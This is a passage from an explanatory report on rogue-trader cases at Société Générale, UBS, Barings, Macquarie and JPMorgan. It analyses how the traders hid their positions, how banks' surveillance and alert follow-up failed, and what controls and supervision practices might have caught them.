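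Old cases are useful because traders copy one another. Rafeld describes Adoboli's scheme as a clone of Kerviel's, so rules based on Kerviel's 2008 case might have exposed it. A fair test would build a detection model from all the known cases except one and check whether it detects the one left out. Neyret and colleagues suggest adding artificial abnormal trades to real data, which gives more examples, but only of schemes someone has already imagined.

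Investigators also need to know why a model raised an alert, or they won't know what to ask. *How to spot outliers* (2026), a paper on errors in banks' risk figures, notes that researchers working on detection methods have paid little attention to explaining why a case was flagged.

### The weekly report at Macquarie

Macquarie's London branch could have found its rogue trader by counting each trader's entries on its list of cancelled, amended and backdated trades. He repeatedly changed the clearing dates of his 426 false trades to keep them out of the reconciliation, which added entries to that list. According to the FCA's 2024 notice, he was responsible for 9,269 entries between June 2020 and December 2021, which was more than 100 a week and 70% of his desk's total.

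His supervisors received the list every week in a spreadsheet of thousands of lines, too long to review, so they relied on a summary at the top of the email. The summary left out exchange-cleared futures until May 2021, and after that the software marked changes to them as already explained. The summary also didn't show whether one trader was making most of the changes. A high share would have given a supervisor a clear reason to question the trader, though it would not have proved fraud.

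Internal auditors had pointed out the lack of trend analysis in February 2020, four months before the first false trade. Macquarie already had a project to improve these controls but gave it few dedicated staff. The auditors did not formally check its progress until September 2021. A committee approved the faulty rules in November 2020 despite unanswered questions about the reconciliation those rules relied on.

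An ordinary limit report finally exposed the trader. On 23 February 2022 he closed a trade and then reversed the closure, which caused a limit breach. He confessed at a meeting the next day.

### Trades the software never received

Macquarie at least had the evidence in a spreadsheet, but JPMorgan's market abuse software never received billions of orders and trades. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks in the United States, found gaps on at least 30 trading venues and fined the bank $250 million. The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million. The CFTC (2024) ordered the bank to pay $200 million but credited it with $100 million for the other penalties, which brought the total to about $448 million.

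On one American exchange, the gap lasted from 2014 to 2021. Most of the missing orders came from three algorithmic trading firms that reached the exchange through JPMorgan. The bank checked some of its surveillance data for completeness every quarter, but it exempted data directly from exchanges, which staff regarded as a "golden source". The exchange's data may have been accurate, but JPMorgan had not set up its systems to take in all of them. It discovered the problem in 2021 while connecting to a new exchange.

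JPMorgan had promised better surveillance in 2020, when it settled a case over spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others. Those improvements failed, according to *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action* (Johnson, 2024). Banking Dive reported that the bank's own review of the missing data, nearly complete by February 2024, had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients. That is reassuring, though the bank had an interest in that result. The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why in detail, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

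Smaller firms make similar mistakes. Dinosaur Merchant Bank introduced a new order system in June 2024, and its surveillance software then missed about $3.05 billion of client trades in four months. The firm noticed in October but did not fix the problem until May 2025, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA fines investment firm over market abuse controls failure* (2026). The FCA fined it £338,000. In 2024, the FCA described another firm whose insider-dealing alerts did not work for three years because nobody had switched on a news feed, as Mondaq's *The UK's Financial Conduct Authority Discusses Gaps In Firms' Surveillance* reports. The FCA's August 2025 review of algorithmic trading firms found that some had not updated their surveillance to match the growth and complexity of their trading. Some also had no formal procedure for investigating alerts, according to Linklaters' *FCA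 finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

Most of these gaps would have been easy to find. The nightly count suggested earlier for reconciliations would also show how many trades never reached the monitoring software. After every change to the system, staff can also run a dummy suspicious trade through a test version to check that it triggers an alert. Without these checks, staff cannot tell whether an absence of alerts means that traders are honest or that the software is broken.

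### Privacy and staff objections

The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that about a dozen banks were using IBM's Watson to monitor everyday communications, including the tone of emails. IBM also described using changes in credit scores to predict which traders might go rogue. The article was reposted by Behavox, which sells monitoring software. *Mitigating rogue-trading behavior by means of appropriate, effective operational risk management* proposes regular psychological examinations for traders.

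Employees have good reasons to object. A credit score may fall because of a divorce or an illness, which the bank would then be treating as a sign of dishonesty. In the earlier example, about 98% of the traders under suspicion had done nothing wrong. Employees who know that software analyses every message may also stop putting doubts in writing, and the bank would lose useful warnings.

Defenders of monitoring usually argue that traders commit the bank's money and that a hidden loss can put their colleagues out of work. This is a strong argument for monitoring trades and work messages, but a much weaker one for using credit scores and personality tests, which can't show whether a particular trade exists. The bank can check that by calling the counterparty.

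A bank can limit the intrusion by starting with trade records and having people read messages only when a trade needs explaining. It should let the trader respond before an alert affects pay or promotion. It can also tell staff what data it collects without revealing the alert thresholds, since the Macquarie trader exploited the one he knew.

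## Following up alerts

When software or a reconciliation flags a trade, someone has to ask the trader about it, decide whether the answer is true, and close the alert or take it further. At Société Générale, control staff queried Jérôme Kerviel's trades dozens of times in just over a year and a half. Until January 2008 they accepted his answers without checking them with anyone outside the bank.

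### How Kerviel hid his positions

Kerviel's desk sold turbo warrants, options that end early if a share or index reaches a set price. His job was to hedge them and to profit from small price differences, and the desk's net position had to stay within €125 million. In 2005 he began making unauthorised bets on shares, and in early 2007 he began making much larger ones on share index futures, mainly on Germany's DAX. That year he bet that prices would fall, holding positions of about €30 billion in July and again in October. By the end of the year he had closed them and was hiding €1.5 billion in gains.

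In the first 18 days of January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale built up a €49 billion bet on rising prices, almost 400 times his desk's limit. The bet had lost €6.4 billion by the time the bank finished selling it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his earlier gains.

Kerviel had to hide his gains as well as his positions, because a desk with his duties could not have earned €1.5 billion. Société Générale's General Inspection department, which investigated the case, found three methods:

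| Method | Number found | What it hid | Why routine checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious trades opposite to the real position | 947 | The position and its unrealised gain or loss | Kerviel cancelled them before confirmation or settlement |
| Fictitious purchases and sales of equal size at different prices | 115 | Gains or losses on positions he had closed | He cancelled these early too |
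| False provisions, which are adjustments to a valuation | At least 9 | Gains, for a few days or weeks | Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month |

On 1 March 2007, for example, Kerviel recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The two entries left his position unchanged but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which offset a real gain elsewhere.

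Few of the 947 trades named a counterparty that anyone could have called. In 743 of them, the counterparty field was blank or contained a placeholder such as "pending". Another 202 named an internal counterparty, usually the subsidiary ClickOptions, and only two named an outside bank. Some of the blank entries may have been honest mistakes. But if the bank had refused to count a trade as a hedge until it had a named counterparty, more than three quarters of these trades would have been useless to him. He would presumably have turned to other methods, but those were more likely to be discovered.

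### Alerts by department

The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange in which a control function had found an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10.

| Department | Direct link | Indirect link | No established link | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (middle and back offices) | 16 | 0 | 4 | Who is the counterparty? |
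| Operations and Finance together | 12 | 0 | 1 | Why do the desk's figures differ from the accounts? |
| Finance | 6 | 7 | 0 | Why do the bank and its subsidiary disagree? |
| Risk | 4 | 18 | 5 | Why is the desk over its limit? |
| Front office | 1 | 0 | 0 | Why are brokers' fees so high? |
| **Total** | **39** | **25** | **10** | |

Kerviel raised the front-office alert himself, when he queried €1.2 million of fees.

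Other counts differ. The alerts listed in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), published that February, add up to 75. The press also used that figure, for example in *SocGen Pounded on Losses and Revelations* (2008), an article reposted on the blog hersantowibowo. The final report lists 74. Neither total is a count of missed chances to catch Kerviel, because many of the alerts concerned limits or account balances that his false trades had only partly affected. Even the 39 may be slightly too high, because in one of those cases the inspectors recognised a possible fraud technique but established no link to his hidden position.

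The dates of the alerts show how early the bank could have acted:

| Date | Hidden position in index futures | Directly linked alerts so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2007 | €2.6bn | 7 |
| End of June 2007 | €28bn | 22 |
| End of October 2007 | €30bn | 35 |
| End of December 2007 | None | 36 |
| 18 January 2008 | €49bn | 39 |

Nobody saw the pattern partly because the alerts were scattered among departments, as is commonly said, but three employees raised 15 of the 39 alerts between them, one of them jointly with a colleague. One middle-office employee queried Kerviel's trades seven times between January and October 2007, and six of those queries concerned trades with no named counterparty. Anyone who looked back through that employee's emails would have seen the same trader and the same problem repeatedly.

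### Answers that closed the question

In February 2007 back-office staff compared the bank's futures with the records of Fimat, the group's own brokerage firm, which was the check most likely to expose a false future. They found a discrepancy on one of Kerviel's trades. But the middle office emailed to say that the trade would be cancelled, and the back office closed the matter.

In April, staff who compared the trading system with the accounts found a difference of €95 million, of which €88 million came from three entries for DAX futures with a "pending" counterparty. Finance asked for proof, and Kerviel blamed turbo warrants that had reached their set price and ended. In May he forwarded an email about settlement problems with such warrants, which he had forged to look as if it came from a counterparty. By then staff were also asking about 74,000 DAX futures, worth roughly €14 billion.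 The middle office told two of Kerviel's superiors about the anomalies and his inconsistent explanations, but neither reacted, and staff accepted the corrections he proposed.

A Finance employee compared the bank's records with those of ClickOptions and found differences in earnings of €242 million in May, €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion in June, and €0.8 billion in July. The employee asked Operations about them, as the procedure required, and Operations blamed a mistake in the counterparty's name. The employee did not tell a manager, and the procedure did not require it. ClickOptions belonged to the same group, so calling its staff would have been easy.

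Risk staff were used to faulty data, so they put most of Kerviel's limit breaches down to recurring problems in recording trades. They told him and his manager, then checked that the reported figure fell back within the limit, a check that a trader who can add and delete false trades can always pass.

Kerviel used seven forged emails and sent four of them to the same employee. The inspectors exposed the forgeries by searching the bank's email archive, which held no such messages from the supposed senders.

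### The trading assistant

Some of the answers came from Kerviel's trading assistant, a middle-office employee who recorded his trades and was supposed to do the first checks on them. The assistant reported to Operations, which was independent of the traders. Other departments normally took their questions to him first, so his replies carried more weight than Kerviel's. When the middle office asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged.

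The inspectors suspected that Kerviel's assistant had colluded with him. The assistant had entered false trades, and seven provisions of more than €50 million appeared under his name, although provisions rarely exceeded €1 million. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with a value for Kerviel's trading, €1,464,129,513, in the subject line. The inspectors estimated the hidden gains on that date at €1,487 million, and they thought nobody could have arrived at the assistant's figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

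The email is strong evidence that the junior employee knew of an enormous gain, but weaker evidence that he understood the fraud, because he might have run the calculation Kerviel asked for without knowing what it meant. The inspectors could not question him during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel later stood trial.

For someone following up an alert, the assistant's reply was not independent evidence that a trade existed, whatever his motives. He was either honestly repeating what Kerviel had told him or had a reason to lie.

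### Letters from Eurex

In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel traded DAX futures, sent the bank two letters about his activity. In one, it asked about the strategy behind purchases of 6,000 futures in two hours. The futures were worth almost €1.2 billion, more than nine times the desk's net limit. The purchases could have been innocent if the desk had sold a similar amount elsewhere, but someone needed to check that it had.

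The bank's compliance staff asked Kerviel for an explanation, passed it on to Eurex, and sent his manager a copy as a form of verification, but the manager did not react. Kerviel's answers left some questions unanswered and contradicted Eurex about whether he had been buying or selling. Eurex had got this wrong, so the contradiction alone proved little. The compliance staff could have checked who was right by looking up the trades in Fimat's records. The bank offered a conference call in its second reply, on 10 December, but Eurex did not accept.

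That same November, Fimat began looking into the rapid growth in revenue at one of its desks, which Kerviel used. Its investigators suggested that Fimat and the bank jointly examine the increase in trading. Fimat's managers thought this premature, and the inquiry was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud. An employee at Société Générale who knew about both inquiries would have had good reason to ask Fimat for a full list of Kerviel's positions.

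### From a capital calculation to a telephone call

Kerviel hid his 2007 gains behind eight fictitious forwards with ClickOptions. On 2 January 2008 he asked Operations to change the counterparty to Baader, a small outside broker, and the next day he supplied a false document with the terms. The bank's daily risk reports had excluded the forwards while the counterparty was internal. Once the counterparty was Baader, the reports included them as money that an outside firm might fail to pay.

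On Monday 7 January the daily report showed a risk of €2.3 billion on Baader. Risk staff thought such a high figure must be a mistake and passed it to a support team in the front office. An employee there asked Kerviel about it the next day, and he replied that the trades represented "the give up of puts made late" and that he would rebook them. The employee later admitted not understanding this answer. On 9 January a colleague asked him twice to correct the problem, and that evening he cancelled the forwards. He also asked his assistant to enter a provision the next morning, which hid the gains again. The alert disappeared on 10 January, and Risk closed the matter.

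Banks must hold capital against the risk that counterparties will not pay. Finance was calculating this requirement for the end of December, using a file sent on 8 January that still contained the forwards Kerviel later cancelled. On 15 January staff saw that these trades had added about €3 billion to the risk-weighted total on which the requirement depends. The support team replied that Kerviel had cancelled them, but Finance kept asking because it needed to know what the bank had held on 31 December.

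Kerviel claimed that Finance had already approved his treatment of the trades, but staff there could find no record of the approval. Operations said it had received confirmations from the broker, but Kerviel had forged them. One Finance employee who had asked Operations to investigate later described his own email as excessive zeal.

At a meeting on 17 January, Kerviel learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with Baader. He then said that his real counterparty was another bank, which reduced the figure to about €390 million. A trader should know who is on the other side of a genuine trade worth billions. The Finance staff did not yet accuse him of lying, but that evening they asked for a signed contract.

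On Friday 18 January an employee from the trading division, surprised that a broker would have such large trades, went to see Kerviel and kept questioning him. Kerviel produced another forged email. That evening a manager who knew someone at the supposed counterparty offered to call the next day. On Saturday the counterparty denied the trades, and on Sunday staff found the €49 billion position.

The inspectors' timeline of these events mentions 28 employees besides Kerviel. If one of them had called Baader on 8 January, the bank would probably have found a much smaller position than it eventually did. If Kerviel built the position at a steady pace, it was about €19 billion by then. If someone had called in the last days of December, the bank would have found €1.5 billion of gains and no index position.

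### Procedures followed and controls missing

Société Générale's inspectors concluded that control staff had generally followed their procedures, with only three failures, one in Operations and two in the front-office support team. In their view, staff had not gone beyond the procedures to test Kerviel's answers, and the bank had lacked several controls that would probably have exposed him. It did not check cancelled or amended trades, trades with deferred start dates or placeholder counterparties, unusually large positions, or provisions during the month.

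The French authorities were harsher. Days after the loss became public, the head of the Bank of France said Société Générale had not always properly followed up on warnings, according to AP's *Societe Generale CEO holds job* (2008). In July the Commission bancaire, then France's bank supervisor, reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. Its decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), describes serious weaknesses in the system that went beyond a series of individual mistakes. Revue Banque points out that the penalty was for poor controls and did not settle whether the trades were fraudulent.

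The two accounts largely agree on the facts. The supervisor also found that staff gave priority to clearing anomalies, and that the bank had no way to identify a trader who caused an unusual number of them. But the supervisor showed that the bank had chosen to go without some of the missing controls. The bank had checked provisions every day until 2006, when it automated the monthly check and dropped the daily one. Each of the nine false provisions was larger than €60 million, so a daily check would have had a good chance of catching the first in July 2007. Internal auditors had also recommended stricter treatment of confirmations, amendments and cancellations, but the bank was slow to act. The supervisor also found that trading assistants were not independent of the traders in practice.

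A control was also missing on margin payments. From April 2007 Kerviel's main trading account was responsible for about a quarter of the deposits that the equity derivatives division owed Fimat's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November. The team that covered these deposits received daily figures for each account, but it only had to cover the total and did not know that one account was Kerviel's. Back-office staff had to add more than €500 million in cash on five occasions in the first 18 days of January 2008, compared with once in all of 2007, but no procedure required them to ask why.

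The inspectors' finding is therefore accurate but does little to defend the bank. If an email from the trader is enough to satisfy a procedure, following that procedure perfectly won't stop a trader who lies. PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for the bank's board, found that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation was true. In Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008), the directors also acknowledged that the back and middle offices had concentrated on executing trades correctly and were not alert enough to fraud.

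The bank also had a financial interest in whether its controls were blamed. Mediapart later reported that the bank could keep a tax rebate of about €2.2 billion only if its own control failings had not caused the loss. Kerviel accused the bank of negligence, according to the Mail & Guardian. The supervisor had less at stake than either, which is a reason to give its criticism more weight.

The junior staff don't deserve most of the blame. Trading volumes had doubled in a year and the middle office was short-staffed. An employee who spent a day tracing one odd trade would have fallen behind on the rest, and nobody had made finding fraud part of their job.

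### When to close an alert

It would be better for the person handling the alert to start by asking someone the trader can't influence. As with a confirmation, they should contact the counterparty directly or, for an internal trade, the staff who keep the other side's records. If a trade has no named counterparty, the trader should have until the end of the day to name one. Until then, risk staff should exclude the trade when they calculate the desk's hedges.

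Staff should never close an alert just because the trade was cancelled. The counterparty to a real trade must have agreed to the cancellation and can confirm it, while a false trade still requires an explanation of who entered it and why. Staff should also save a copy of the records as they stood when the alert arose, since the trader may change them later. Finance found Kerviel's forwards because it happened to have such a copy.

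An alert should stay open if the person handling it doesn't understand the trader's answer. Several employees could not follow Kerviel's explanations in January 2008, and the fraud came to light because some of them kept asking.

Large amounts should go to senior people automatically, so that a junior employee does not have to decide whether to make a fuss. A bank might use a scale like this:

| Amount in question | Who must be told | Deadline |
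|---|---|---|
| Under €1m | The leader of the control team | One week |
| €1m to €50m | The head of the control department | Next day |
| Over €50m | The heads of Risk and Finance | Same day |

Under these rules, the €95 million difference in April 2007 would have reached the heads of Risk and Finance the day staff found it. The bank should apply the scale to the size of the trade as well as the discrepancy, because a small discrepancy can point to a huge false trade. It also needs to adjust the amounts for each office. PwC found that Société Générale's new thresholds for large trades did not suit its smaller foreign offices well enough.

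Finally, the bank should keep all alerts in one register, sorted by trader. If three alerts in a month had triggered a review, Kerviel would have faced one in January 2007, when his position in index futures was still around €1 billion. Such a rule would also lead to reviews of many honest traders. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for people who had used similar techniques or shown similar warning signs. They examined 315 employees and found no other case. Reviewing so many people is a lot of work, but a first review could be little more than asking brokers and counterparties for a list of the trader's open positions.

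Société Générale struggled to implement its new controls. By the end of April 2008 it had an escalation procedure, but technical problems had delayed the new check on margin payments. Staff in the division that traded bonds, currencies and commodities were supposed to confirm that trades with deferred start dates were genuine, but their backlog of unreconciled trades was so large that they could not begin.

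## Supervising a trader who makes money

Société Générale's control staff at least asked Jérôme Kerviel who his counterparties were, but his managers never seriously asked how he earned more than the rest of his desk combined. Supervisors are well placed to ask this because they know what each trader is supposed to be doing and roughly how much it should earn. However, they look hardest at losses, and a trader's profit improves their own results.

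A large profit can be a warning sign even when it is real. Joseph Jett's profits at Kidder Peabody were false, and comparing them with the cash received would eventually have exposed them. But when a trader makes money on a position ten times the permitted size, the cash arrives, and supervisors have to ask about risk to discover that the bank could just as easily have lost the same amount.

### A profitable summer at UBS

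Kweku Adoboli worked on the desk at UBS in London that traded exchange-traded funds, shares and index futures, both for customers and for the bank itself. He had been hiding trades since December 2008, at first on a much smaller scale. According to the FSA, the desk's net revenue was $9 million in 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. The Swiss regulator FINMA's figures, as reported by the trade magazine Financial Planning, were $11.7 million for 2010 and $63.7 million for the first half of 2011. By either set of figures, the desk earned at least five times as much in those six months as in all of 2010. FINMA found that most of the revenue came from trading for the bank's own account.

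Managers expected some revenue growth because the desk had moved in April 2011 to a new division with higher limits, which were soon set at a net $100 million during the day and $50 million overnight. But revenue rose several times faster than the limits, and the desk's managers did not ask why. Product control did not ask for a detailed explanation either, although the positions in the end-of-day reports could not account for the profit.

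Between 23 June and 15 July the desk exceeded its limits four times. In one case, according to FINMA (2012), Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million. The manager congratulated him, and only later reminded him that he needed permission to exceed the limit. According to the FSA, the manager also informed his own superior. The market had moved about 3% in Adoboli's favour. If it had moved 3% the other way, UBS would have lost $6 million on a position it had not allowed, and the manager would probably not have congratulated him.

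The manager was in New York because of the April move, whereas the previous supervisor had sat close to the desk in London. UBS planned to hand over the supporting arrangements in stages and had not finished by September. The report on cancelled, amended and late fund trades therefore still went to the old supervisor, who acknowledged its warnings although he no longer ran the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and then went only to the traders.

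The warnings became more serious in August:

| Date in 2011 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August | Adoboli had recorded futures trades late | The supervisor passed on his promise to fix them that day |
| 19 August | Internal futures had no matching side | Managers rebuked him in writing but did not investigate properly |
| 24 August | 209 million Swiss francs in the July accounts remained unexplained | A committee concluded that no money was at risk |
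| Throughout August | Adoboli asked product control to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses | A junior controller did not adequately challenge the requests |

Adoboli explained the internal futures by saying that he was building a position for a fund provider and had been too busy to record the fund trades properly. His managers called this unacceptable, but they treated it as bad record-keeping by a trader whose position was genuine.

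A suspension lets product control leave an item out of a desk's result while someone corrects a recording error. FINMA found that Adoboli persuaded product control that $1 billion of losses in the trading systems were recording errors that he would soon correct. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, so readers saw only the adjusted total. The $1.6 billion he asked to suspend that month was about 30 times the desk's second-quarter revenue, far too much for a junior employee to approve alone.

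Operations staff could have warned the supervisor. From June, the unexplained differences, or breaks, on the desk's trades sometimes exceeded $1 billion. But the staff saw their job as helping traders clear breaks, and usually did so based on whatever explanation the trader gave. Some middle-office employees hoped to become traders. The desk had also produced so many breaks before that junior staff expected them. UBS's supervision software let Operations flag items for the supervisor, but staff apparently never used this feature.

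Prosecutors said Adoboli's bonus meanwhile rose from £15,000 in 2008 to £250,000 in 2010, according to the news site Rappler. UBS accepted him onto a junior management programme, although he had clearly and repeatedly broken its rules. It discovered the unauthorised trading on 14 September 2011, three years after a review of its defences against rogue traders, and lost $2.3 billion.

### Barings and the riskless profit

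Managers at Barings believed that Nick Leeson was making money by exploiting price differences between Singapore and Osaka, with almost no risk. The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that this business at one point accounted for more than 60% of the revenue of the group's derivatives operations worldwide. The chairman, Peter Baring, found the earnings "pleasantly surprising" (Davis, 1995, *Barings brought down by old-style approach*).

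The theory should have made them more suspicious. Any trader with access to both exchanges could see the same two prices, and competition normally keeps such gaps small and brief. At a profit of 10 index points per matched pair of contracts, or about £31 at the time, Leeson would have needed over 900,000 pairs to make the £28.5 million he reported for 1994. That is roughly 3,600 pairs every trading day, without rivals competing the profit away. The Board of Banking Supervision thought managers should have regarded the profits as abnormal and examined them closely long before the collapse, according to Kenneth Clarke's statement in Hansard (1995).

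The Reserve Bank of Australia points out in partial defence that real arbitrage on this scale would also have involved huge positions and large margin payments, so neither looked strange to people who believed in the strategy. That helps explain why they kept sending money, but not why they accepted such a high profit from a business they considered riskless.

The bank's asset and liability committee could have challenged the theory. But The Independent reported that Leeson's direct boss, Ron Baker, repeatedly assured the committee that the unusually large trades were risk-free and that he knew the clients apparently behind them. Baker ran the group whose results included Leeson's profits, so the committee needed an opinion from someone outside that group.

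### The €22 million that Kerviel could not have earned

Kerviel's reported earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, which was 59% of his desk's total. Of this, €18 million supposedly came from business with clients and €25 million from proprietary trading, where he had earned nothing the year before.

His authorised proprietary strategy began in July 2007. Société Générale's traders had noticed that some competitors had mispriced their turbo warrants for the more volatile market. A trader would buy such a warrant and sell index futures as a hedge. If the index opened sharply lower the next day, the warrant ended and the trader lost at most its price, while the futures could gain more than that.

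Inspectors at Société Générale later reconstructed these trades and found that they had required €916 million of futures as hedges and earned about 0.6% of that amount, or €5.5 million. Kerviel made about €3 million of this, and another trader made the rest. At the same margin, €25 million of profit would have required almost €4.2 billion of hedges, more than four times what the whole desk had used. Kerviel's manager could have made this comparison from the bank's trade records without knowing that any trade was fictitious.

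The inspectors could not fully determine how much of the other €22 million came from unauthorised intraday bets and how much from hidden overnight positions. They found that Kerviel had moved €39.3 million of his hidden gains into one portfolio, where they more than covered a €36 million loss on shares. Unlike Leeson, he was reporting some real profits, but they came from positions the bank had never allowed.

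Senior managers might not have noticed Kerviel, whose €25 million ranked 15th among the division's 143 proprietary traders, which was high but not extraordinary. On his own desk, he had no effective supervisor at a crucial time. The desk's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody took over until April. The most senior trader approved most of the monthly results, but in March Kerviel approved those of his own main portfolio. By the end of that month, he had built his €5.5 billion position in index futures.

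Société Générale's rules partly allowed this. They required someone in the front office to approve each day's result and comment on any profit or loss above €500,000, but let managers delegate the approval to the trader concerned.

The new manager had worked on structured transactions and had no particular knowledge of trading. He checked that the desk stayed within its net limit, but he did not regularly consult the software used to explain profits or the database of the day's trades. The inspectors thought that regularly checking either one could have led him to discover the fraud. His superior knew that he was inexperienced, but gave him no written instructions until November.

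There were also clues in the cash flows. In July 2007 that superior learned of two borrowings of €500 million each for Kerviel's main portfolio and did not react. A monthly spreadsheet showed the unusually high cost of the portfolio's margin deposits, but the bank sent it only to an executive five levels above Kerviel, not to the two managers closest to him, who could have made sense of it.

### Why managers let it pass

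Managers' pay is the most obvious explanation. Barings paid out half its profits as bonuses. Davis calculates that Leeson's losses would have cut the group's 1994 profit before bonuses and tax from £204.8 million to £19.8 million, and the bonus pool from £102 million to about £10 million. He thinks pay was an important reason nobody senior asked the obvious questions until it was almost too late. Bonuses explain why Barings' managers might have preferred not to ask, but those managers would also have lost heavily from letting a known fraud continue. A manager may also tolerate a trader without sharing in his profits. David Cronin, Allfirst's treasurer, let John Rusnak carry on even though Cronin's bonus did not depend on Rusnak's trading.

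UBS took back bonuses and withheld half the deferred pay of employees involved in the failures, more than £34 million altogether. The threat of such a penalty could make a manager think harder about a trader's profits, but only if the manager has some reason to suspect them.

There is better evidence that supervisors lacked expertise. FINMA found that UBS's control staff understood too little about the desk to challenge it. At Barings, a 1993 reorganisation put merchant bankers in charge of overseeing equity traders, according to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*. But the Board of Banking Supervision rightly did not accept complexity as an excuse. A manager doesn't need to know how to price a warrant to ask why a new strategy with few trades has made €25 million.

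Trust made managers less likely to ask such questions. Kerviel's last manager told the inspectors that he had relied on his traders to answer queries, including those from the control departments. FINMA likewise thought UBS had relied on trust where it needed control.

Traders' status and the fear of losing a star probably mattered more at some banks than others. Leeson told the Chartered Management Institute that people still do not want to challenge traders who make a great deal of money. He has an interest in blaming the culture, but Rusnak's manager at Allfirst did warn back-office staff that they would lose their jobs if the bank lost Rusnak's profits. The explanation fits UBS less well, since Adoboli was still fairly junior. His desk's profits and his friendly explanations for everything seem to have been enough to keep people from challenging him.

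Growth made all this worse at Société Générale. The number of front-office staff in Kerviel's part of the bank rose from 4 to 23 in two years, and his managers were also dealing with the effects of the American mortgage crisis on other business. Overwork is a fair reason for missing one odd trade among thousands, but managers with so little time should have started by examining the trader who brought in most of the desk's profit.

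### Research on forgiving high performers

Experiments support the suspicion that people judge successful colleagues more gently. In *Above the law?*, Campbell, Welsh and Wang (2023) surveyed 587 employees and their 124 supervisors at a large American telecommunications company, then ran experiments with working adults. Supervisors judged the same kind of misconduct less harshly in higher performers. How much that judgement affected promotion depended on how strongly the supervisor valued results above all else.

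*Performance matters* reports a similar pattern from a multi-stage survey of doctors and an experiment in which people read about a fictional employee. Supervisors generally disapproved of unethical employees but more readily excused those who performed well. In three studies with 1,040 people, Matthew Quade's team at Baylor University found that high performance could also make colleagues less likely to shun an unethical employee, according to Insurance Journal's *Getting Away with Unethical Conduct* (2016).

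The experiments are stronger evidence than the surveys. In a survey, a supervisor who likes an employee may rate both their work and their conduct highly, which would produce the same pattern without any forgiveness. An experiment can vary performance while keeping the misconduct the same, but participants judging an imaginary employee have no bonus at stake and no desk to run.

None of this research deals with traders. It fits the limit breach at UBS quite well, because the manager knew about the breach and responded mildly. But it can't explain why UBS missed a $2.3 billion loss, since managers can only forgive misconduct they know about.

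### What the managers knew

The inquiries mostly contradict the idea that managers knew everything and looked away while the profits lasted. Société Générale's inspectors found that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. This finding is not conclusive, because the inspectors worked for the bank, did not review every email and telephone recording, and could not question the manager who left in January 2007. But they did criticise the managers, and they published evidence that the former manager had tolerated smaller offences.

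That manager had been exchanging emails with Kerviel since November 2004 about intraday bets that had nothing to do with Kerviel's job. In July 2005 he discovered an unhedged overnight position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. He reprimanded Kerviel informally and missed the fictitious trades that had hidden it. Tolerating the small bets gave Kerviel more freedom, and probably made a busy futures account look less strange.

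The regulators' accounts of UBS also describe managers who knew about breaches and breaks, but not about the real positions behind them. John Hughes, the most senior trader on the desk, is a partial exception. The FCA later banned him over failings related to the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *Ex-UBS ETF trader banned for failings related to $2.3 billion losses*. The case concerned the "umbrella", an unreported store of profits and losses that Adoboli used to smooth his results. Because Hughes was a fellow trader, the ban does not show that the managers above the desk knew.

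The evidence on Barings is more disputed. The Independent reports that Baker told a parliamentary committee that Simon Jones and James Bax, the managers in Singapore, had covered up Leeson's forgery of his name. Baker was defending his own record, and the forgery concerned a £50 million gap that auditors had found only weeks before the collapse, so his claim is weak evidence about the previous two years. A High Court judge later made a finding of negligence, citing "a high level of fault" among managers in both London and Singapore, who had kept funding Leeson without seriously investigating why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

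### Asking where a profit came from

A supervisor should treat a large unexplained profit like a limit breach by recording it, reporting it outside the desk and keeping the matter open until someone has checked the explanation. To know which profits are too large, the supervisor needs an estimate of what the trader's strategy could reasonably earn within the set limits.

The UBS figures show how this could work. Suppose a trader holds $100 million of index futures every day for a quarter of 63 trading days, guessing each morning whether to buy or sell. If the index's daily volatility is 1%, the standard deviation of the trader's result is $1 million for one day and $1 million × √63, or about $8 million, for the quarter. In about 19 quarters out of 20, the result would fall between a $16 million loss and a $16 million profit. Adoboli's desk earned $52 million, more than three times the top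 of that range.

This would have given the supervisor a specific reason to ask what the desk held that could earn so much. It would not have proved that the trader had broken his limits, because the desk had customers, it could trade several times a day, and its new limits may not have applied for the whole quarter.

The trader should answer with specific trades, giving the largest position, how long it was open and who was on the other side. Staff can then check the answer against broker and clearing house statements. If the explanation is customer business, the fees should appear in the profit attribution. If the trader says a position briefly exceeded the limit, the supervisor should treat the breach as if it had lost money.

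Someone in risk or finance, not the supervisor alone, should decide whether the answer is good enough. That person's pay should not depend on the desk, and he or she should know the product well enough to argue. Until that person is satisfied, the bank can hold back any bonus, promotion or higher limit based on the profit. The trader should never approve his or her own results, even for a month while the desk has no manager.

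When a supervisor leaves or a desk moves, the bank should name a new supervisor who starts the same day. The new supervisor should confirm that each report has arrived, because a missing report can be mistaken for a sign that the desk is quiet. At UBS, a month of such checks would probably have shown that the reports were still going to London.

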